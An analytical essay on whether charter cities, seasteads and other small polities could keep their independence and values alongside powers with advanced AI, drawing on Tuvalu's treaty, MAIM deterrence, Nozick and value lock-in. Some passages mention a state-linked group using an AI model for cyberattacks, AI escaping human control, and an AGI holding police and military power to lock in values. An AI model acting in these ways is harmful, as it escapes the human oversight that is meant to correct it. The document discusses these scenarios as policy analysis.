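Most small states look for a stronger ally. In *The Theory of Shelter*, Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) argue that small states need political and military support, economic support, and a flow of people and ideas from larger states or international organisations. This help matters before, during and after a crisis. After the 2008 financial crash, Ireland, an EU member that used the euro, got assistance faster than Iceland, which was outside both the EU and the eurozone.

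A protector can attach conditions that take away much of the independence it is supposed to protect. Monaco, Singapore and Tuvalu have given quite different things in return for protection.

Monaco has about 39,000 people on two square kilometres of the French coast. Under a 1918 treaty, France agreed to defend Monaco's independence, and Monaco agreed to use its sovereignty in line with French political, military and economic interests. In 1962 France set up customs posts at the border because President de Gaulle was tired of French people and companies using Monaco to avoid tax. The next year Monaco agreed to tax companies that did much of their business elsewhere, and most French citizens who had moved there had to pay French income tax. Other foreigners living in Monaco still pay no income tax. A 2002 treaty made the relationship more equal, but France still expects Monaco to respect France's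 fundamental interests in its foreign policy.

France tolerated Monaco's unusual laws for a long time, but objected once its own citizens used them to avoid French laws. An AI power might similarly ignore a few thousand people living without its systems, but object to a polity that attracted its engineers or let its companies avoid its rules.

Singapore provides more of its own defence. Since 1967 it has drafted young men for about two years of service, and it budgeted S$23.4 billion (roughly US$17 billion) for defence in 2025. Its forces train in other countries because it has so little space. Singapore has also let the American military use its bases since 1990, under an agreement that now runs to 2035, without becoming a formal ally, and it trades heavily with China. This gives it more freedom than Monaco has. But Singapore has around six million people and a rich economy, and no charter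 city or seastead is close to it in size or wealth.

Tuvalu's bargain with Australia is the closest to what a new polity could expect. Tuvalu's highest point is a few metres above the sea, and its government asked for closer ties after a panel of prominent Tuvaluans studied the options (Prime Minister of Australia, *Joint statement on the Falepili Union between Tuvalu and Australia*). The treaty came into force in August 2024 and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move to Australia to live, work or study (Prime Minister of Australia, *Entry into force of historic Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union*). At that rate, a number equal to the whole population could leave in about 36 years.

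The Falepili Union treaty, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) as *Treaty text Falepili Union*, requires Australia to help if Tuvalu asks for assistance with military aggression, a major natural disaster or an international health emergency. But the duty is subject to Australia's "domestic processes and capacity", which leaves room for a reluctant government to do little. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement to any security or defence arrangement with another "State or entity", including arrangements on policing, border protection, cyber security, telecommunications and energy infrastructure.

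That clause would matter a lot if Tuvalu wanted to choose its own AI. A contract with a Chinese or American company to defend its government network would probably need Australia's consent, since a company is an entity. Tuvalu must also make its immigration and passport controls compatible with, and accessible to, Australia's systems. So the treaty covers many of the systems that an AI power would most want to supply or inspect.

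No court can hear a dispute about Tuvalu's treaty with Australia, and either country can suspend its obligations by written notice while a dispute lasts. This gives Tuvalu little legal security, but it can leave on twelve months' notice. Leaving would be much harder if Australian agencies ran half its government by then.

PINA, a Pacific news agency, describes the security clause as an Australian veto and reports that a former Tuvaluan leader called the agreement "shameful". *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. The criticism is serious by that standard, but Tuvalu gave up control over only part of its foreign policy. It still has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, for example, while Australia does not. The deal looks reasonable given how little Tuvalu could do to defend itself, though a polity founded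 to escape outside influence would have trouble accepting it.

### Does AI favour the strong?

In Spolaore's model of a war of secession, a side with weapons worth *w* fights a side with weapons worth *W*, and the first side's chance of winning is

*w*/(*w* + *W*)

If *w* is 1 and *W* is 99, the weaker side has a 1 percent chance of winning. Making everyone's weapons ten times better leaves this unchanged. If only the weaker side's weapons improve that much, its chance rises to about 9 percent, and if only the stronger side's do, it falls to 0.1 percent. A small polity's prospects therefore depend on whether AI improves its defences faster than it improves a large state's attack.

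There are good reasons to expect that a very small polity could not stay independent of powers with advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that national power will come to depend more on AI chips than on population. That would help a small polity only if it could get enough chips, and one that buys them abroad can have only as many as the sellers allow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that a small early lead could compound, because capable AI helps its owner develop better AI. If so, a small polity would fall further behind every year even if it spent sensibly.

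AI has already reduced the work needed to attack computer networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, but a government that once had too few skilled hackers to spare any for a minor country could now attack one. Tiny governments were already vulnerable. In late 2022 an attack knocked the government of Vanuatu, a country of around 300,000 people, offline for weeks, and officials went back to pen and paper.

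Defenders can use the same technology to find and fix flaws. In the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Several teams released their systems for anyone to use. A small polity can't hire hundreds of security experts, so it would gain more from these systems than a large one.

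Finding a flaw is easier than fixing every machine that has it. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI may favour attackers partly because power grids and water systems run on old software that operators are slow to update. A new city has an advantage because it could build its systems from scratch and keep them simple. That would protect it from criminals and perhaps from a moderately capable state, but an AI power could still use far more computing power to look for flaws.

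Drones could also both help and threaten a small polity. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, though outside analysts could confirm far fewer. The drones cost a few hundred thousand dollars in total and destroyed aircraft that Russia can't easily replace. Some of them reportedly used AI to keep going when they lost their signal.

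But Ukraine is a country of tens of millions with a large army and foreign support. A polity of 10,000 people who each produce $50,000 a year would have $15 million for defence if it spent 3 percent of its output, less than a thousandth of Singapore's defence budget. That might buy 300 drones at $50,000 each, or three modern interceptor missiles at $4 million each. The drones could inflict serious losses on a landing force of a few hundred soldiers, but they could not stop a blockade or a missile. The whole polity might also fit within the area of one airfield, and Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue that small territories in general have little room to absorb an attack and recover.

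A small defence might still be enough to deter an attacker who doesn't want the place very much. Tonga probably would not have sent anyone to Minerva's reefs in 1972 if a dozen armed drones had been waiting. The same drones would do little to deter an AI power that believed its survival was at stake.

Surveillance probably widens the gap too. A foreign intelligence service could follow everyone in a population of 10,000 if AI read their messages and tracked their phones. The people who matter politically might number fifty. According to The Wall Street Journal, the American military used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro, though it isn't clear what the model did. A small government could use AI to watch its own coast, but it would learn much less about Washington or Beijing than they could learn about it.

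AI could help small governments most with administration. Thorhallsson and Steinsson note that small states often lack the staff even to study a foreign policy question properly. A ministry with five employees could now use AI to compare tax treaties, translate laws and prepare for negotiations. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help draft and review its laws. That September Albania named an AI system called Diella as its minister for public procurement, but Microsoft had helped to build it, so the appointment did little to make Albania independent of foreign technology.

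In the model of country size, cheaper administration lowers *k*. Suppose the $10 billion government from the earlier example spends $4 billion on administration and $6 billion on defence. If AI cuts administration to $1 billion and nothing else changes, the best size falls from 10 million people to about 8.4 million. But if AI also doubles the cost of an adequate defence, *k* rises to $13 billion and the best size grows to 11.4 million. AI would therefore help small polities more when another state already defends them, as in Tuvalu, than when they try to defend themselves.

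### Why attack a peaceful polity?

AI powers might not ignore a community that had a large data centre, even if it threatened nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a country with the only superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could develop weapons that nobody else could resist. Rivals would not trust its promise to behave well, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres.

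They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and want governments to make it explicit so that nobody races for superintelligence. The target they describe is a large power, usually the United States or China. A small polity would be in a worse position because it could host a dangerous project, perhaps for a company fleeing regulation elsewhere, but could not threaten anyone else's.

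The argument also doesn't depend on the polity's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to destroy a capability before Iran had it. They also worry about AI that escapes everyone's control, which even the best-meaning developer could cause. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a related proposal for an international ban whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country that had not joined.

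A power would attack if it thought the expected harm from waiting was greater than the cost of the attack. With *p* for the chance that the project is dangerous, *L* for the loss if it is and *C* for the cost of attacking, the condition is

*p* > *C*/*L*

An attacker needs less evidence to attack a weaker target. Suppose *L* is 1,000. Attacking another nuclear power might harm the attacker by 200, because it could lead to war, so the attacker would want to be at least 20 percent sure. Attacking a polity with no army and few allies might harm the attacker by only 5, so a suspicion of half a percent would be enough.

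Critics have raised several objections to MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a country that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. They also worry that bad intelligence could cause a premature attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe their rivals' progress. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, given that they have been only months apart.

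Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They think threats can work even if the limits are somewhat vague, as long as governments keep talking about what they would tolerate. This is a fair reply for two large states with embassies, spies and hotlines, but a polity with a foreign ministry of five people might never learn what those limits were.

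The objections also offer little reassurance to a small polity. If deterrence fails because a determined rival carries on regardless, the powers might still use force where it carries little risk. If nobody can tell what a data centre is doing, harmless ones are more likely to be attacked. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts would be more reassuring, because a power that expected no decisive winner would have less reason to strike anyone.

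Better data centre security could put a small polity in more danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop one would have only missiles left. A polity that built an impenetrable data centre could therefore face an air strike where a cyberattack would otherwise have been likely.

A small polity would be safer if it had no computing on that scale and let outsiders check. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest inspecting data centres and using chips that report their location. A town that ran ordinary AI models for its schools and clinics could accept both measures without losing much. It would then have foreign inspectors on its territory, as many countries with nuclear reactors do.

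Some American strategists prefer to avoid preventive attacks altogether. Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the powers restrain themselves and reassure each other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that the United States should prepare to withstand dangerous developments, whoever causes them, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. A small polity should hope that these ideas prevail, since a power that feels able to survive a surprise has less reason to attack on suspicion, but it would have almost no influence over whether they do.

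### Rival protectors, or only one

A small polity with two possible protectors can refuse a bad offer from one of them, much as the Bajau Laut could turn to another coastal lord. Suppose protection is worth 100 to the polity, a rival power would provide it in return for concessions worth 30, and switching protectors would mean a loss of 10. The current protector can't ask for concessions worth more than 40 without losing its client. If the polity had no alternative, the protector could ask for nearly 100.

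The Pacific islands have been able to choose between rival powers. When Tuvalu and Australia signed their treaty in 2023, Australia and the United States were competing with China for influence in the region (TRT World's *Australia, Tuvalu sign treaty to counter climate crisis, bolster security*). In 2019, Tuvalu had turned down Chinese companies' offers to build artificial islands. Australia's offer of residence might have been less generous without this competition.

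Rivalry between larger powers can also restrict a small state, as it did in neighbouring Kiribati. Kiribati wanted to upgrade an American-built airstrip on Kanton Island, and China was studying the work at its request. But Kiribati has a treaty with the United States about the use of such sites, and the two powers competed over the airstrip, according to The Strategist's *The Falepili Union and the question of Pacific sovereignty*. Each wanted Kiribati's friendship partly to keep the other out.

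The same motive made buffer states so vulnerable in Fazal's study. Rivalry helps a polity that both powers would like to have on their side but neither fears losing. It becomes dangerous once the polity has something that could decide the contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's chip factories give many countries a reason to protect it, but they also make its future matter much more to both China and the United States. A small island that lives on fishing might therefore be safer than one with a chip factory.

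If one power won the AI race outright, a small polity would lose its alternative protector and the rival that might have punished the winner for breaking a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how a leading country could reassure others that it would respect their sovereignty. Its ideas include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, limiting what the hardware allows models to do, and changing who inside the government can use the most powerful systems. More speculative ideas include holding something in escrow and making systems degrade automatically.

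These measures might work while the leader still needed other countries' cooperation. Once it no longer needed them, it could rewrite the documents and replace the officials, as Honduras replaced its judges. A hardware mechanism would be harder to undo, but the winner would presumably also control the factories that made the next generation of chips. The measures would have to be in place before anyone won, while the leader still had something to gain from being trusted.

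However, the winner might have little reason to interfere. San Marino, a republic of about 34,000 people, is surrounded by Italy and could not resist an Italian invasion. When Napoleon's army reached the area in 1797, he is said to have offered the republic more territory, which its leaders declined. Italy later unified around San Marino and left it independent. But after San Marino opened a casino in 1949, Italian police obstructed traffic at the border, and in 1953 San Marino agreed to give up the casino.

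## Would new jurisdictions keep more ways of life open?

Suppose a few new polities survive, as San Marino has, because their neighbours see little reason to take them over. Advocates hope that people there could live by values the AI powers don't share, and that the risk of losing residents would push those powers to treat people better. A few thousand people could keep an unusual way of life going, but changing how a large power behaves would probably take millions of departures.

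### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known defence in 1974, in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. Most of the book argues for a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. Nozick wondered whether anyone would fight for such a limited state. He answered that it would let people form any community they liked inside it, so that each could look for their own utopia.

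Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world and live in it with the other people you imagined. Everyone there can stay or move to a world of their own imagining, and the people in that world can leave too. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave an "association", and one that some people are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin". He then asks which associations would last.

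In Nozick's argument, a tyranny wouldn't be stable because people could leave it. If you made yourself king and lived off everyone else, they would all prefer the same world without you, and would go there. More generally, an association is stable only if no smaller group within it would all be better off by themselves. Economists have a related idea, the core of a game, which Nozick notes includes every equilibrium of a competitive market. His argument appeals to people who see government as an industry, because communities have to offer their members a good deal or lose them.

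*Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009), a post on the blog A Thousand Nations, points out that people in this model can leave a world or create a new one without giving anything up. Nozick wrote decades before Romer proposed charter cities. Another post on the blog, *The Framework Is Libertarian but Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009), connects his framework to new jurisdictions, suggesting seasteads, charter cities and free zones as ways to give people more options. It concedes that real communities affect their neighbours and need some way to settle disputes.

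Nozick's condition could be hard on people who need help. Suppose a hundred people each produce goods worth 50 and share everything equally. One of them falls ill, produces nothing and needs care that costs 30. Everyone's share drops from 50 to 49.2, so the other 99 would be better off leaving together and having 50 each. They might stay out of affection, or because they would want the same care if they fell ill, but the condition doesn't require them to.

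Israel's kibbutzim are rural communes whose members once shared their income equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky has found that better educated members were more likely to leave, and most kibbutzim now pay people different wages. Equal sharing lasted for decades even though members could leave, but free exit favours communities that suit people with good prospects elsewhere.

### Writers on AI and lock-in

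The philosopher William MacAskill is the best-known writer to propose charter cities as protection against value lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he suggests founding them for "almost every social structure we can imagine", including Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, to find out which produces the best society. Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022) quotes the passage and connects it to MacAskill's worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, could keep one ideology in power for as long as civilisation lasts. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he also wants fairly free migration so that people can "vote with their feet".

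Matt Johnson, who wrote the Quillette review, dislikes the plan. He doubts that people would vote to live under anarchist communitarians, and argues that political scientists can learn what works by comparing existing societies. He thinks Shenzhen, MacAskill's example, grew because of market reforms that had similar effects in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The reforms were familiar, but Beijing still tested particular laws in Shenzhen before adopting them nationally. Nobody has to vote for an anarchist city if only volunteers move there, but relying on volunteers makes the experiment less informative. A city of convinced anarchists might run well on rules that would fail among people who had never agreed to them.

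Other work on lock-in doesn't make this connection. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether AI could preserve a set of values for a very long time, and makes no case for new jurisdictions. Neither does Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which MacAskill wrote for a research nonprofit. It recounts how a government that ruled the world might keep its values in force:

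- It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution.
- It would give the AGI enough control over the police and army to do so.
- It would store copies in several places, so that nobody could destroy them all.
- It would reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals, as if American judges could summon James Madison to ask what he had meant.

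MacAskill lists competition between countries among the things that have kept societies changing, but a new polity that keeps its own values doesn't necessarily prevent global value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define this lock-in as happening when all *powerful* actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A city of 60,000 people with no army isn't a powerful actor, so the world could be locked in even if the city's values were different.

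The city's residents would live the way they wanted, which is valuable in itself, but their values would shape the wider future only if the city became powerful or outsiders copied it. Shenzhen's rules spread because leaders in Beijing wanted to learn from them. A government that had fixed its constitution forever would have no reason to learn from a new city's rules.

MacAskill also considers a world where defending territory becomes much easier than taking it. Weak groups could then keep what they had, perhaps forever, so who held what at the start would matter enormously. MacAskill doesn't read this as a reason to found new polities soon, though others could. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others.

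A world of secure small jurisdictions could also contain some terrible ones. The founder of a city could use AI to enforce its charter permanently, just as a world government could, and bring up each generation to approve of it. Such a world might have hundreds of ways of life, with each person stuck in one.

The same technology could make promises to a zone much harder to break. MacAskill describes treaties that two countries build into all their military and police AI, with a way to verify that both have done so. A host whose police systems obeyed such a treaty couldn't easily close a zone, even if its legislature voted to. But a mistake in the treaty would be just as hard to undo. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that people would want such strong commitments when they already have contracts, elections and legislation.

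Goldstein and Salib are also less worried about lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in depends on an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had such dominance. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent it. They imagine a civilisation spread over many planets, with several levels of government, where the widest levels impose the weakest requirements and some planets mostly govern themselves.

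People in such a federation would already have much of what the founders of charter cities want. But the argument works best if AGI emerges in liberal democracies that stay liberal. New polities would be most valuable if that didn't happen, although a power that had ended democracy at home would probably be willing to interfere with a small town abroad.

Goldstein and Salib list MacAskill's later proposals, which include guarding against AI-enabled coups, giving citizens access to superintelligent advisers and extending the rule of law to space. These are mostly changes to existing governments.

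### How many people could go?

The existing projects have room for very few people. The figures for Próspera, Network School and Gelephu add up to about 12,000 people, most of whom live in the town that Gelephu inherited. Even with Morazán and the few people at sea, the total is probably below 15,000.

Gallup estimated from its 2021 surveys that about 900 million adults would like to move permanently to another country, or 60,000 for every resident of a new project. Most of them presumably want better pay or more safety and would choose Canada over Roatán, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for new jurisdictions. But if even 1 percent of them wanted to live in one, that would be 9 million people. Shenzhen grew by about 1.35 million people in the 1980s, so housing them would take nearly seven cities growing that fast for a decade.

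A way of life can survive with far fewer people. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024 because they have large families and most of their children stay. They have no territory of their own and live under ordinary American and Canadian law with a few exemptions. This is much easier to arrange than a charter city, but it depends on a tolerant state.

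Putting pressure on a large power takes many more people. Say a government gains *g* from an unpopular policy for each resident who stays, and loses *v* for each one who leaves because of it. If a share *s* of the population leaves, the policy still pays as long as

*g*(1 − *s*) > *v*·*s*, or *s* < *g*/(*g* + *v*)

If the government gained $100 per person from the policy and lost $20,000 for each person who left, it would drop the policy once about 0.5 percent of the population had left. In a country of 300 million, that is 1.5 million people, or a hundred times the combined population of all the existing projects.

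Advanced AI could remove most of the pressure that the threat of leaving puts on governments, while giving people new reasons to leave. If machines did most of the work, a government might lose only $1,000 when someone left, and it could then tolerate the departure of 9 percent of its people, or 27 million.

Goldstein and Salib question the assumption behind this. They argue that even if AI became better than people at everything, people might keep well-paid jobs because the AI's time would be worth more on other tasks. They also argue that a state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners' cooperation. That is plausible, but if only a few people owned the AI, they would have most of the leverage that comes from being able to leave.

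### Who can get in?

In Nozick's model, anyone who dislikes every existing world can make another, but in real life a person who leaves one place needs another to admit them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but no right to enter another. If every new polity can choose its residents, a person might be free to leave any of them but not be admitted anywhere else.

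Most people can't afford to join the existing projects. A year at Network School cost $18,000, more than the world's average output per person. Morazán, with its cheap housing, was the main exception. Prices might fall if many cities competed for residents, but such cities mostly want people who pay taxes or have useful skills, and would probably make few offers to someone like a retired cleaner with diabetes.

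Admission rules also help a community keep its character. A Buddhist town of 5,000 that admitted every applicant could have a non-Buddhist majority within a few years, which might then vote to change the town's laws. So a polity that wants to preserve unusual values has a good reason to be selective, but this makes it less useful as a refuge. A large number of polities might together preserve unusual values and offer refuge more easily than one could.

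The power to expel people is another difficulty. Network School reportedly held it over members who talked to journalists. A landlord who evicts a critic does limited harm if the critic can find another flat and is still a citizen of another country. Expulsion would be much worse in an independent polity whose residents had given up their old passports. Elected seats on a city's council are also worth less if the company running the city can expel a voter who campaigns against it.

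Children don't choose where they live. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the possibility that parents in an isolated community might neglect their children's education so badly that they couldn't function anywhere else. At eighteen, they would have a legal right to leave but no practical way to use it. Requiring some schooling everywhere could address this, but the wider state would then have to decide what every child should learn, and some communities exist because their members don't want the state to decide that.

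The United States compromised with the Amish in 1972, when its Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. This helped the community survive, but it also made leaving harder for anyone who later wanted a job that required a high school diploma.

### Imported values

A new jurisdiction could control its borders and write its own laws, but its residents might still get much of their advice from a foreign AI model. Children might use the model as a tutor, and officials might ask it to draft laws. The model would affect what people thought was normal without anyone ordering them to change their minds.

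AI models differ in the values they express. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In 2023, researchers at Anthropic put questions from international opinion surveys to a language model. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers moved closer to opinion there but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Newer models may do better, but somebody still decides how they should behave.

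A small polity is especially exposed to a model's assumptions because it has few people to check the answers. A large country can employ its own lawyers, teachers and theologians to challenge a model's draft, while a tiny ministry might simply accept it. The polity could take an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that others can run it, and train it further on local laws and religious texts. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. The extra training would probably change the model's answers on obvious local issues, but it is less certain to change subtler assumptions, such as how much weight to give a person's wishes against those of their parents.

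Residents could also refuse to use advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib liken people who isolate themselves to protect their values to a visionary who retreats to the desert and may die there. They argue that isolation works in the long run only if it doesn't put the community at a competitive disadvantage. If the outside economy grew by 10 percent a year and the community's by 2 percent, people outside would become nearly ten times richer relative to the community over thirty years. The Amish show that many people will accept a lower standard of living for the sake of their community. But they also trade with the country around them, use its hospitals and rely on it for defense.

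### Would exit weaken reform at home?

Exit can weaken voice, as Hirschman warned. Goldstein and Salib use a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that suggests one way this could happen. In the model, a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite could promise to tax itself more, but the majority expects it to break that promise once the danger has passed. So the elite gives people the vote, which is harder to take back. If the angriest tenth of the population could move to a charter city, the danger of revolt would fall, and the elite might never have to grant the vote.

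Hirschman's 1993 essay on the end of East Germany describes how exit came to strengthen opposition after weakening it for decades. In 1989 so many people left for the West at once that they exposed the regime's weakness and encouraged others to protest, including crowds in Leipzig who chanted that they were staying. About 340,000 people left that year, roughly 2 percent of the population, and West Germany treated all of them as citizens. Today's charter cities and seasteads could house less than a twentieth of that number.

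The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) that exit may do the most harm when money can leave more easily than people. Jacobin's *The Libertarians Who Dream of a World Without Democracy* (2024) summarises his argument that zones free investors from the limits popular sovereignty normally places on them, and that some admirers of zones would like private contracts to replace democratic government altogether. Review of Democracy's *A World Without Democracy* (2023), an interview with Slobodian, also links the uneven legal landscape of modern globalisation to imperial and colonial rule.

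The projects in operation fit this description fairly well. In Itana, Próspera and Dubai's financial centre, a company can get different rules or courts while its workers stay under the old ones.

Defenders can reply that governments created most of the world's zones, often to attract jobs that their voters wanted, and that capital could escape taxes through offshore companies long before anyone proposed a charter city. A democracy can also change its mind about a zone, as Honduras did. But Slobodian's charge is strongest in cases like Honduras, where a treaty lets investors demand compensation when a vote goes against them.

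A commenter on *What if we could redesign society from scratch*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people may use a country's schools, hospitals and research to become rich, then move to a charter city when they should be paying the taxes that fund them. The commenter thinks this would lead to a race to the bottom. Countries could partly prevent it by taxing their citizens abroad, as the United States does. A poor country would find this much harder, because foreign banks have less reason to report to it.

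### Can a company govern legitimately?

Advocates of private cities usually defend company rule on the grounds that newcomers consent to it by signing a contract. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He said one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. An adult who moves to Próspera and has somewhere to go back to has consented much more clearly than that man.

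This defence doesn't cover everyone the city affects. The resident's children will be in the position of Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard the ship asleep, and the neighbours in Crawfish Rock never signed an agreement.

Nozick's "Tale of the Slave" challenges the belief that voting makes government legitimate. A master treats a slave more and more gently, then hands his power to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide everything by vote. They later let the slave vote too, but his vote matters only if the others are exactly tied. Nozick asks at what point he stopped being a slave. The story shows that a majority can oppress people, but it does little to support company rule, because a person who exchanges 10,000 masters for a board of directors still has a master and loses even the small chance of breaking a tie.

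Nozick's minimal state looks a lot like a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes it as having executives, a board, shareholders and clients, and no elections. Customers normally restrain a company by switching to a competitor, but this state has a monopoly on protection. The entry says the only other check seems to be some constitutional limit, and that Nozick doesn't mention any. A private city in a country full of alternatives is in a better position because residents can leave, but its legitimacy would weaken as those alternatives disappeared, which could happen in a world of a few AI powers.

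Advocates also argue that small communities are easier to govern well, and that many existing states are governed badly. Both points have some merit. A resident of a small town can complain to the manager in person, and a factory worker from Choloma may be safer behind Morazán's gates than outside them. But in Pullman, a company town near Chicago, the railway-carriage company that employed the residents also owned their homes. It cut wages during the depression of the 1890s without lowering rents, which helped cause the strike of 1894. Four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered it to sell the houses.

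American courts have also limited company rule. Police in Chickasaw, an Alabama town owned by a shipbuilding company, arrested a Jehovah's Witness for handing out religious leaflets on the pavement. In 1946 the US Supreme Court overturned her conviction because owning the streets didn't entitle the company to suppress free speech there. This seems a reasonable model for charter cities, because a company can run the roads and the water supply well, but its residents need basic rights enforced by a court it doesn't control. An independent seastead would have no such court unless it accepted a foreign court's authority.

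### Could a zone become a haven for unsafe AI?

A jurisdiction that can write its own rules could also attract AI developers who want to escape safety limits, and the government of a poor zone might welcome a rich laboratory. If most countries agreed not to train AI beyond some level, a single zone that stayed out could defeat the agreement's purpose. Goldstein and Salib mention Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that new technology may make very destructive weapons cheap. If advanced AI is dangerous in that way, a community's rules on it affect everyone, unlike its rules on marriage or religion.

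Nozick's framework can accommodate a limit of this kind. His minimal state exists to stop communities from harming each other, and it may also restrain people whose methods of protecting themselves are too risky for others, as long as it compensates them. An AI agreement could likewise compensate polities that accept the limit by giving them secure access to other countries' models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

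Nuclear inspections also show that a limit can place little burden on those with little to inspect. About a hundred states with hardly any nuclear material, including Monaco, San Marino and Tuvalu, have signed a protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency that suspends most of the usual checks. The agency tightened the protocol in 2005 because the original version gave it too little information to judge whether a state still qualified. AI inspectors could similarly leave a town alone unless it bought large numbers of chips.

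This works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's 2025 law counts a model as a frontier model. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the run would need

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

About 32,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, would use about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. A small jurisdiction could hardly hide that much power use. But if, every year, better methods halved the computing needed, the same result would take only about 1,000 chips after five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors would then have to check many more buildings, and eventually perhaps what people ran on their own machines.

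For now, a narrow limit on AI seems compatible with wide self-government. A ban on training the largest models would barely affect a monastery, a fishing village or a gene-therapy clinic. It would mainly affect people who had moved to a zone to build such models, and they have a weak claim to be left alone if their work could harm everyone else.

Enforcement is harder to reconcile with self-government. In September 2026 Forethought published an essay on superintelligent surveillance aboard every space probe, "to prevent galactic anarchy". An authority that could watch every polity closely enough to prevent dangerous AI could use the same access to suppress a religion or a political party, and would be close to the dominant institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*. It would be safer to divide enforcement among several rival powers and limit inspectors to chips and data centres. But the rivals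 might disagree about what they had found, and a developer in a zone could finish training a dangerous model during the delay.
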